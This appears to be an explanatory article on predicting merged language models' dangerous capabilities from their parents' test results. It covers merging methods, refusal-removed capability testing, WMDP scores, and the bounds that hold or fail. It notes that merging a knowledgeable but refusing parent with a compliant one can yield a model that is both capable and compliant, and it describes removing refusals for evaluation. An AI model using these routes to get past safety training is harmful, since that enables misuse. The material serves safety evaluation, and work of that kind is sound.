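# Predicting a Merged Model's Dangerous Capabilities from Tests of Its Parent Models

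## How models are merged, and what testing the parents is meant to show

Model merging makes a new AI model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds to its input. Merging requires no training data and no further training. The resulting model, called a merged model or a merge, takes no more computation to run than any one of the models that went into it (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*).

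Before releasing a model, many developers test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with a biological or cyber attack. Two models that both passed such tests can then be combined into a merged model that nobody tests. There are too many possible merges to test each one, so it would be very useful if test results for the parent models, the released models whose weights go into the merge, could be used to set limits on what the merged model can and would do. Whether they can depends on how merging works and on exactly what someone claims the parents' tests show.

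### Fine-tuning, adapters and task vectors

Merging requires open weights, meaning weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. People who use a closed model through a chatbot or a programming interface cannot merge it because they do not have its weights.

Most open models start from a base model, which developers train on general text in a long, expensive run. Fine-tuning briefly continues that training on narrower material, such as worked mathematics problems, which changes the weights slightly and gives the model a new specialty. Many people train only an adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is a small set of weight changes that they store and share separately from the base model. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers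 in total, and their product gives a change for every entry of the large matrix.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea on which most merging now rests, the task vector. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, number by number, and what remains is everything that fine-tuning changed. (An adapter, multiplied out, is already a task vector.) A merge of $n$ parents is then

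$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

$\theta$ is a model's full list of weights, $\tau_i$ is the task vector of parent $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is a coefficient that the person merging chooses. The formula returns the base model if every coefficient is 0, and returns the parent itself if there is only one and its coefficient is 1. Coefficients can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the task vector from the original model's weights, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

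Suppose a model had only three weights. The numbers below are made up.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Parent A | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.70 |
| Parent B | 0.56 | −0.70 | 1.10 |
| Task vector of A | +0.40 | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| Task vector of B | +0.06 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 0.73 | −0.44 | 0.90 |
| Merge by task arithmetic, coefficients 1 and 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
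| Merge by TIES, two largest changes per parent | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.70 |

For the task-arithmetic row, the first weight is 0.50 + 1 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.93, and the same calculation gives the other two.

### Four common methods

Plain averaging takes the mean of the parents' weights. In the formula, every coefficient is 1 divided by the number of parents, so each parent's changes shrink to a half, a third or less of their original size. Task arithmetic lets the developer choose the coefficients. Ilharco and colleagues tried different values on validation data and kept the ones that scored best.

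*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the damage in merges to two kinds of interference. Small, useless changes in one parent dilute important changes in another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. The method first trims each task vector to its largest entries (the top 20% did about as well as the full vector). For each weight, it then picks the sign whose changes have the larger total size, and averages only the changes with that sign. In the example, trimming removes A's +0.02 and B's +0.06. On the third weight, A's −0.30 outweighs B's +0.10, so B's change is dropped. The merged model keeps A's main changes and B's main change at full strength, whereas plain averaging halved them.

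*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the surviving entries by $1/(1-p)$ to compensate. At $p = 0.5$, A's change of +0.40 becomes either 0 or +0.80, and the average over many draws is still +0.40. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and in some models 99%, with little effect on the fine-tuned skill. Task vectors with fewer nonzero entries overlap less, so people usually apply DARE first and then combine the results by task arithmetic or TIES.

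A recipe is the merging method together with its settings, and a statement about "merges of A and B" means little unless it specifies the recipe. Yadav and colleagues merged fine-tuned copies of the language model T5-large that averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. Plain averaging produced a merge that scored 59.6 across those tasks, while task arithmetic scored 73.5 and TIES 74.4, both at default settings. Retention, the share of the parents' ability that remains in the merge, therefore ranged from about 67% to 84% for the same parents. The ranking of the methods also varied. On one of the image models in the same comparison, plain averaging beat task arithmetic by five points.

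### Why the parents need a common base

Adding weights position by position makes sense only if each position does the same job in both models. Two networks that started from different random weights lack this match, even when their architecture (the layout of layers and connections) is identical. Reordering the units inside a layer, and adjusting the neighbouring layers to match, doesn't change a network's behaviour. For a simple network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, Song and Zheng count $(n!)^L$ arrangements that compute the same function. Averaging two networks with unrelated arrangements blends unrelated units, and accuracy collapses. Fine-tuning from a shared base avoids this problem because each unit keeps its place and roughly its role.

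Song and Zheng also give a bound for the plain average of two parents. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and $K$ for a constant that limits how sharply the loss curves:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

Two fine-tuned versions of one base lie close together, which keeps the right-hand side small, so the merge cannot be much worse than its parents. Bounding the danger requires a limit on how much *better* the merge can be. The same smoothness assumption implies that the merge's loss cannot fall below the parents' average by more than the right-hand side. This limit is close to useless in practice as a ceiling on danger, because $K$ is very hard to measure across a model with billions of weights, and a small drop in loss can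 go with a large jump in the share of tasks that a model completes.

Models usually need a common base to merge well, but having one does not guarantee a good merge. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, whereas continued pre-training on large amounts of text moves weights by around 0.03, and DARE then stops working. To merge models without a common base, Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, developed an algorithm that lines up the units of separately trained networks before averaging them. Hobbyists also sometimes stack whole layers from unrelated models, known as "Frankenmerging", but this differs from the merging described here because it involves no arithmetic on weights.

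### Capability, safeguard and tendency

A tester can want to know three different things about a parent.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The tester tries hard to bring out the capability, using good prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and records the share of tasks the model solves. On dangerous subjects, the tester also needs a way past the model's refusals, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero whether or not it knows the answers.

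Tests can also show whether safeguards hold. A safeguard is trained behaviour, chiefly refusal, that keeps a model from using a capability harmfully. The tester sends harmful requests in the form a user might send them and measures the share that the model answers, called the harmful-compliance rate.

Tests can also measure behavioural tendencies, such as whether a model insults, flatters or misleads people when nobody has asked for harm. The tester collects many ordinary outputs and counts how many show the behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, measured toxicity by scoring a thousand outputs with an automatic classifier.

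The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI models, also makes this distinction. Signatories describe a model's capabilities separately from its "propensities", and they compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model "fully elicited".

Measuring knowledge and compliance separately matters more when models are merged than it does for a single model. Suppose parent A could correctly answer 60% of questions on a dangerous subject but complies with only 5% of requests, so about 3% of harmful requests get a correct answer. Parent B complies with every request but knows almost nothing about the subject, so its rate is 2%. A tester who recorded only these combined rates would consider both parents nearly harmless. Now suppose their merge can answer 40% of the questions correctly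 and complies with 60% of requests. If knowledge and compliance are independent, 24% of harmful requests succeed, which is eight times parent A's rate, even though the merge knows less than A and complies less often than B.

### Three claims, and the simplest ceiling

Tests of the parents most easily support a forecast of the typical merge, for example, that merges of these parents by this recipe will score around 40%, give or take five points. A forecaster can get this right without knowing which merges will be unusual. Typical retention varies by model and task, however. According to *Will it Merge?* (2026), fine-tuned models differ widely in how much performance they keep after merging, and they lose less on tasks the base model already did well.

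A ranking must also tell merges apart and put the riskier ones near the top, so that someone with time for only fifty tests can run them on the merges most likely to be dangerous. Predicting the same average for every merge may be a decent forecast, but it can't rank them. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) used a simple linear formula to predict how successfully two fine-tuned image models would merge, based on 28 measures of how the models relate to each other. On tasks not used to fit the formula, the predictions had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with the actual results, so they explained between a fifth and a half of the variation. That is better than picking merges at random, but many results would still be far from the predictions.

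The hardest claim to establish is a ceiling, a level that a merge's capability is shown not to exceed. A forecast can still be useful with a few large errors, and so can a ranking with some pairs in the wrong order, but a single merge above the ceiling disproves it.

The simplest ceiling anyone could propose is that no merge exceeds its best parent. For a capability score $C$, one skill at a time,

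$$C(\theta_{\text{merge}}) \le \max\big(C(\theta_{\text{base}}), C(\theta_1), \dots, C(\theta_n)\big) \quad \text{for every recipe in a stated set.}$$

The base model belongs in the list because small coefficients bring the merge close to it. If fine-tuning weakened some skill in every parent, a merge near the base could outscore them all just by keeping more of that skill. The set of recipes needs to be stated because a rule that holds for averages may not hold for coefficients above 1. These push a model past its parent in the direction of the fine-tuning, which Song and Zheng describe as a way to amplify a capability. In practice, the rule would also need a margin for measurement error, since a score of 40% on a hundred questions has a standard error of about five percentage points.

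The idea that a merged model can't exceed its best parent has some support. Merging involves no training on new data, and interference usually removes some of the parents' abilities, as the T5 results show. Yu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities already present in the base model. But they also report merges that outscore every model that went into them, so the best-parent ceiling should be tested rather than assumed. Most of the available evidence on this ceiling and the two weaker claims concerns harmless skills, such as school mathematics and coding, in models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, so applying the results to biological or cyber attacks requires a further inference.

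### Random, typical and searched merges

Every one of these claims is about some population of merges, and the population depends on who is merging and why.

A researcher can draw parents and coefficients at random from a fixed list. The results can then be generalized to the whole list, but few people would publish a merge made this way. A hobbyist instead picks parents with a good reputation, uses the default settings of a toolkit such as mergekit, tries a handful of variants and uploads the one that did best. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) write in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* that many regard this work as "a form of black art or alchemy" that relies on the maker's intuition.

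Akiba and colleagues replaced the intuition with an evolutionary search. Their algorithm proposes settings for each layer of a DARE and TIES merge, scores the resulting models on a chosen task, and uses the best-scoring settings to generate the next round. The stated goal is a merged model that outperforms every model in the collection, which would exceed the best-parent ceiling. The search used to require a lot of computation because each candidate had to be evaluated on a full test. Crisostomi's version estimates the scores from a small selection of questions, reducing the computation needed for evaluation by up to a factor of 50.

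The best merge someone finds can score far higher than the typical one. Suppose merge scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of five points. A forecast of 40% would be accurate for a typical upload, but someone who tries a thousand recipes and keeps the best can expect about 56%. Selection can also gain much less. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible public models, tried adding each one's task vector to models they had fine-tuned themselves, and kept the best; the average score on four language tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6. But an attacker would be searching for merges that do well on the dangerous task itself, and evidence from random or hobbyist merges does not show what such a search could find.

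### Who needs the answer

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them. Before publishing, they would like an upper limit on the dangerous capabilities of models merged from those weights, including merges found by search and merges with parents that may not exist yet. Under the Code of Practice, signatories state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, merging is an obvious candidate for such a condition.

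A model hub can host thousands of merged models, more than it could seriously test for danger, and a usable ranking would help it decide which to test first. Hugging Face, the largest hub, had more than 2 million public models in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026). Merges are a minority of these. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found 11,594 recorded links from text-generation models to merges in a July 2025 snapshot, compared with 22,928 to fine-tuned models. Each merge accounts for two or more links, so the number of merges is smaller than the number of links but still in the thousands.

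An outside evaluator, by contrast, often has the finished merge but is unsure which models are its parents. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, also found several models on the hub whose stated parents seem to be wrong. Ritch instead uses the weights alone to compute a distance between models, which is near zero for copies and about 1.57 for unrelated models. An even blend of two versions of the small model Qwen3-1.7B was about 0.14 from each parent. Merges that used DARE with nine tenths of the changes dropped were at about 0.8, still recognisably related. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters costs about $30 in computing, not counting download time. The method does not show which of two related models came first,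 so the evaluator still has to work out which is the parent before looking up its test results.

A regulator has to decide what counts as evidence that a merged model is safe. The Code of Practice has a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and a company that relies on it must justify the comparison. If a company used this provision for a merged model, with the parents as the reference, its justification would depend on the best-parent ceiling, separately for capabilities and for safeguards.

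## Testing each parent so that the result carries over

A parent's test result helps in judging a merged model only if it measures something that merging can pass on. Developers usually test the version that users will receive, with its refusals intact, so the score depends on both the model's knowledge and its willingness to comply. A merge can take these from different parents.

### Knowledge and refusal

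The table below uses invented scores for four possible parents. Each parent can correctly answer either 70% or 10% of questions on a dangerous subject, and complies with either 5% or 90% of harmful requests. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests that would get a correct answer, again assuming that knowledge and compliance are independent.

| | Complies with 5% of requests | Complies with 90% of requests |
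|---|---|---|
| Knows 70% of the answers | 3.5% | 63% |
| Knows 10% of the answers | 0.5% | 9% |

An ordinary test would flag only one of these parents, the one that scores 63%. But someone could merge the knowledgeable parent that refuses (3.5%) with the ignorant parent that complies (9%). If the merged model kept all of the knowledge and all of the compliance, it would also score 63%, seven times the best-parent ceiling of 9% based on the combined scores.

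Separate ceilings on knowledge and compliance would have held, because the merge has the knowledge to answer at most 70% of the questions and complies with at most 90% of requests. A harmful answer needs both, so the combined rate cannot exceed 70%, even if the two are not independent. If they are independent, the rate is at most 63%. Most merges lose some of what their parents had, so 63% is close to the worst case rather than a forecast.

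Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) use the same four cases in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* to argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. They reason that a model with no dangerous capabilities may be safe to deploy even if it rarely refuses. That is reasonable for a model on its own, but merging it with a model that has dangerous capabilities and refuses to use them can produce one that has the capabilities and complies. If a model has dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues would allow access through a restricted interface but not the release of its weights.

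Few developers had published test results both with and without safeguards when Bowen and colleagues reviewed their reports in March 2025. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without reporting how the safeguarded versions did. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, while DeepSeek and Alibaba reported almost nothing. Of these developers, only the last three have open weights for their main models, so the least information was available about the models that people can merge.

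### Measuring capability with refusals out of the way

The remedy is to remove the refusals from a copy of each parent and test what that copy can do, then measure compliance separately on the parent as released. The European Code of Practice similarly requires its signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a potential misuser could, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

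Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software for this comparison. Ideally, they would have used realistic dangerous requests with expert-written answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They instead multiply two simpler measurements.

The knowledge score comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also records whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so it gets a valid answer even when the model would have written a refusal.

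To measure compliance, the toolkit sends 283 harmful requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyber attacks. Another language model judges whether each response complies.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusals. The table gives the biology results for Llama, using the only deliberate removal technique they applied at every size. The last two columns show knowledge multiplied by compliance.

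| Llama model | Knowledge, as released | Compliance, as released | Compliance, refusals removed | Product, as released | Product, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

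Removing refusals changed these models' knowledge scores by at most 0.01. The difference between the last two columns, which Dombrowski and colleagues call the safety gap, grows from 0.32 for the smallest model to 0.65 for the largest. The gap dips slightly at 70B because that model already complied with 18% of requests as released. Scores also rose with size on the chemistry questions, from 0.40 to 0.73, and on the cyber questions, from 0.36 to 0.62.

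An ordinary score can be badly misleading, as the Qwen results show. As released, the 0.5B model scored 0.51 for biology knowledge and complied with 74% of requests, for a product of 0.38. The 72B model scored 0.84 but complied with only 21%, for a product of 0.18. The smallest model therefore looks about twice as dangerous as the largest by this measure. With its refusals removed, the 72B model's product rose to 0.82.

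The way a tester removes refusals also affects the results. The technique in the table raised the 8B Llama model's compliance to 73% but lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70. Another technique raised compliance to 98% and lowered answer quality only to 0.92. The WMDP score barely changed in either case, so multiple-choice accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. A damaged copy can comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker, so *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) discards altered versions that lose more than 10% of their general ability.

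Someone assessing a merge should keep the knowledge and compliance figures separate and use their product only as a rough summary. Multiplying them assumes that a model does as well on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. Lucky guesses also inflate the product, since a model that knew nothing would score about 0.25 on a test with four options. Removing a parent's refusals shows only what it can already do, but someone could go further and fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible. None of these models, which have up to 405 billion parameters, was a merge.

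### Blending a model with its own base

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured hazardous knowledge in merges directly. They blended each of two instruct models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions and behave safely, with its base model, varying the instruct model's share from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They then tested the merges on WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge, and ToxiGen, a test about hateful language where a higher score is safer.

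| Instruct model's share | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 56.2 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| 0.1 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| 0.3 | 57.8 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 58.5 | 54.6 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruct model) | 56.4 | 86.4 | 58.4 | 82.8 |

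Hazardous-knowledge scores varied little, from 60.7% to 62.5% for the Qwen merges and from 57.2% to 58.8% for the Gemma merges. Still, all nine Gemma merges scored higher than both of their parents, by up to 2.4 points, and so did six of the nine Qwen merges, by up to 1.7 points. It would therefore have been wrong here to assume that a merge scores no higher than its better parent, but an upper limit three points above that parent's score would have held.

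It isn't clear how much of the excess is real. With about 4,000 questions, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and Hu and colleagues give neither error bars nor repeated runs for this test. Their results on a harmless test suggest that merges really can do better than both parents. On MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the best blend of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.8%, while its parents scored 32.1% and 32.8%, so a three-point margin would have been too small. Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory to explain such gains.

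The ToxiGen scores fell sharply. If safety changed in proportion to the weights, a Gemma blend with one tenth of the base would have scored about 82, but it scored 58.2. The meaning of this drop depends on how the test was run. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of "generative toxicity", which would mean that it scores what the model writes. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, distinguishes this use from another in which the model labels statements as toxic or neutral. But Hu and colleagues ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a common software package whose description of the *ToxiGen* task is "Classify input text as either hateful or not hateful."

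If they used that version, the scores measure how well a model recognises hateful statements. The Gemma base model and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, which would be expected if they gave nearly every statement the same label. The fall might then reflect a lost ability to classify text rather than a greater tendency to produce hate. Either way, ToxiGen doesn't measure refusals, so these results don't show how often the merges comply with harmful requests.

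### Does a public base model rule out new risk?

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "Safety Floor". They argue that because anyone can already download it, a merge between the base and its instruct version adds no new risk and must be at least as safe as the base alone.

Their own results don't fully support this. The Gemma merges had slightly more hazardous knowledge than the Gemma base, and the Qwen merges had slightly lower ToxiGen scores than the Qwen base. A base model is also less useful to an attacker than its knowledge score suggests, because it follows instructions poorly. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the Gemma base model scored 19.4% and the instruct model 77.1%. A blend that was one tenth base model scored 76.2%. If that blend also refused less than the instruct model, it would combine usefulness with compliance, which neither parent does.

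The argument works better if the reference point is the instruct model with its refusals removed, since an attacker who can download the model can also remove them. Results from Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that the model loses little or no knowledge in the process. If the modified model keeps the instruct model's WMDP score, the best blend with the base adds only 2.4 points for Gemma and 4.1 for Qwen.

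None of this applies to a merge of two different specialists. A blend with the base contains the effects of only one fine-tuning run, in a weaker form. If one parent learned virology and the other learned to plan laboratory work, their common base might be poor at both, and we could infer nothing about a model with both skills from the base being public. How often such merges refuse requests is also a separate question.

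### What multiple-choice scores leave out

WMDP tests factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that causing biological harm may also require abilities the test does not cover, such as using tools and reasoning about images. A parent model could be good at carrying out long tasks and still get a low score.

Models can also look up what they don't know. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models did no better than chance when each possible answer was scored separately, without the other options in view. But they did well on a new test of 1,000 questions, which the researchers based on biology abstracts, when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A low knowledge score is therefore weak evidence of what a parent, or a merge made from it, could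 do with a search engine.

Some of the questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25% for random choice. To see how much this matters, let $k$ be the share of answers a model knows and $g$ its success rate when guessing the rest. Its score $s$ is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

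The 1B Llama model's score of 0.57 implies that it can answer 43% of the questions without guessing if it guesses the rest at random, but only 20% if it guesses as well as the longest-answer rule. For the 405B model, the figures are 80% and 72%. This correction is crude because the questions a model can answer without guessing may also be the ones that are easy to guess, but it shows that raw scores can hide much of the difference between two parents. A merge could also gain a few points by guessing better.

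O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868. *BenchMarker* (2026) adds that some of this success is legitimate. A model that picks the odd one out has bypassed the question, but one that infers the question from the options and then answers it has used real knowledge. Dropping every guessable question therefore removes some valid ones.

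### What to record for each parent

For each parent, a tester should record a capability score with refusals removed and a harmful-compliance rate with safeguards in place. The tester has to measure the compliance rate on the parent itself, even though its developer may have started from a model that refused reliably, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusals.

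Evaluators should break down each parent's total score by sub-skill. WMDP's biology questions, for example, cover six topics, including virology and the genetic modification of viruses. If a test had two equally weighted topics, and one parent scored 90% and 30% while the other scored 30% and 90%, both would total 60%, and so would a ceiling based on totals. But a merge that kept each parent's stronger topic would score 90% without exceeding the best parent on either topic.

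Answers to individual questions are more informative still. If two parents each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, their scores don't show how many of those questions are the same. If 400 are, at least one parent is right on 800 questions, and a merge could in principle score as high as 800 without correctly answering any question that both parents missed.

Item-by-item answers also make small differences easier to detect. The best Gemma merge beat its better parent by 2.4 points on WMDP, which is about 96 questions out of 4,000. The strength of that evidence depends on how many questions only one of the two models got right. The published totals are compatible with both 400 and 1,600. If the number was 400, the standard error of the difference would be about 20 questions, and a gain of 96 would be hard to attribute to chance. If it was 1,600, the standard error would be about 40 and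 the evidence much weaker.

Flawed questions show up in these records too. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared accuracy on individual WMDP cyber questions before and after an attack on a Llama model. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the apparent gain in knowledge came from guessing.

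Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their prompt-based attacks three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the results at random 5,000 times and recalculating the score each time. Bootstrapping over questions shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change if someone removed the refusals again or used another technique. To estimate a ceiling, the tester should try more than one technique and keep the highest capability score, along with its upper margin of error.

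The record should also name the exact base model and list every fine-tuning step and merge that led from the base to the parent. An evaluator who doesn't know the base cannot calculate the task vectors or tell which parents are likely to merge well. The base needs the same tests as the parents, because the best-parent ceiling includes it. If a parent is a merge, the record should list its parents too. Two parents that look unrelated may both contain changes from the same specialist, and merging them could restore that specialist's skill to a strength that neither parent has.

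## Forecasting a merge from its parents' scores and weights

An evaluator who has these records can make a simple forecast that the merge will score between its parents on each skill. If parent A can answer 70% of the questions on a dangerous subject and parent B can answer 10%, an even blend should score between the two, perhaps near the midpoint of 40%. Once the parents have been tested, the evaluator can make this forecast without building or testing the merge.

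Forecasting that a merge will score between its parents gives little information when their scores are far apart, such as 10% and 70%. When the parents score almost the same, the range between their scores is so narrow that merges easily fall outside it, as all nine of Hu and colleagues' Gemma blends did on hazardous knowledge.

### Where merges land in practice

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5 with a version specialised in mathematics and, separately, with one specialised in coding. They used plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), which moves from one parent's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line. They then gave the parent and merged models five difficult tests covering general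 reasoning, competition mathematics, reasoning about long texts, graduate-level science and professional knowledge.

Most merges scored between their parents. The exception was competition mathematics, where merges from both pairs scored lower than either parent. The forecast was also less accurate on the smaller subtasks within each test. On these, merges made with TIES and DARE with TIES often scored below both parents, while SLERP merges beat both parents on the most subtasks. Forecasts therefore seem more reliable for broad tests than for narrow skills, which include many dangerous capabilities.

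Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as the structure of words and sentences, from each model's last layer. Nearly all the merges of the instruct and mathematics models encoded more about word and sentence structure than either parent did, even though their test scores mostly fell between those of their parents. Knowledge of grammar is harmless, and a model may not be able to use all the information it encodes. But the result is a reason not to treat an in-between score as proof that a merge contains no more than its parents.

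Public models vary in quality and often have several specialties, so He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, trained their own parents. They started from Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, eight in all, and fine-tuned each one separately for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They then merged these specialists with eight different methods and calculated the average retention across the $n$ domains:

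$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{merge's score on domain } i}{\text{specialist's score on domain } i}$$

A value of 1 means that, on average, the merge does as well as each specialist in its own domain. Merges retained more when the base model was stronger. A forecaster who estimates retention from older, weaker models may therefore overestimate the loss in merges of newer ones.

The average can also mislead someone assessing danger, because one of the five domains is safety, which He and colleagues measured mainly by how often a model refuses harmful requests. A merge that kept all its other skills but never refused could still score 0.8. An evaluator needs the separate ratio for each domain, because a low ratio suggests less danger when it measures a dangerous skill but more danger when it measures refusals.

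The models that hobbyists merge rarely have such distinct specialties. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared six merging methods on sixteen standard tests, using twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each base model, the study merged fifteen random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, as well as all twelve. Only task arithmetic reliably produced merges whose average score beat that of every model that went into them, and the gains were small. The other methods mostly did not noticeably improve on the base model.

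The settings probably explain part of this difference. For task arithmetic, Hitit and colleagues gave every task vector a coefficient of 1, so the coefficients in a ten-parent merge add up to 10, and the merge can lie well outside the region between its parents. For TIES, they averaged the trimmed changes and multiplied the result by 0.1, which keeps the merge close to the base. Whether a merge scores between its parents therefore depends partly on how far the recipe moves the weights.

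These results describe typical merges. Hitit and colleagues report the mean over each set of fifteen random groups, which doesn't show how well the best merge did. A merge can also beat every parent on the average of sixteen tests without beating the best parent on any single test. Apart from the refusal tests in MergeBench, all three studies measured harmless skills, so using their results to forecast biological or cyber capabilities assumes that those capabilities merge in the same way.

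### What the shape of the loss guarantees

Mathematics can replace the rule of thumb with a guarantee, but only under assumptions about the loss. Take all the blends of two parents that lie on the straight line between them:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Suppose first that the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is convex along this line, meaning that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. Then

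$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\lambda) \le (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)$$

If the loss curve between the parents is convex, the merge's loss is no higher than the weighted average of theirs, so the merge is at least as good as that average. This is useful to someone who wants a capable merge, but it sets only a lower limit on capability, and a danger assessment needs an upper limit. A convex curve can fall far below both parents' losses in the middle, which would make the merge better than either parent.

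Convexity is also a strong assumption. Earlier work reviewed by Hitit and colleagues found that interpolating between models with a shared training history reduces performance only slightly. That suggests there is no high loss barrier between such models, but the loss curve can still have bumps, which would make it non-convex.

A ceiling requires a limit on how sharply the loss can curve upwards. Write $D$ for the distance between the parents' weights, $g(\lambda)$ for the loss at $\theta_\lambda$, and $\beta$ for the greatest curvature anywhere on the line. Then $g''(\lambda) \le \beta D^2$. Now subtract a parabola with exactly that curvature:

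$$h(\lambda) = g(\lambda) - \tfrac{\beta}{2} D^2 \lambda^2$$

The second derivative of $h$ is never positive, so $h$ is concave and cannot fall below the straight line between its endpoints:

$$h(\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(0) + \lambda\,h(1)$$

Putting $g$ back in and collecting the terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,D^2$$

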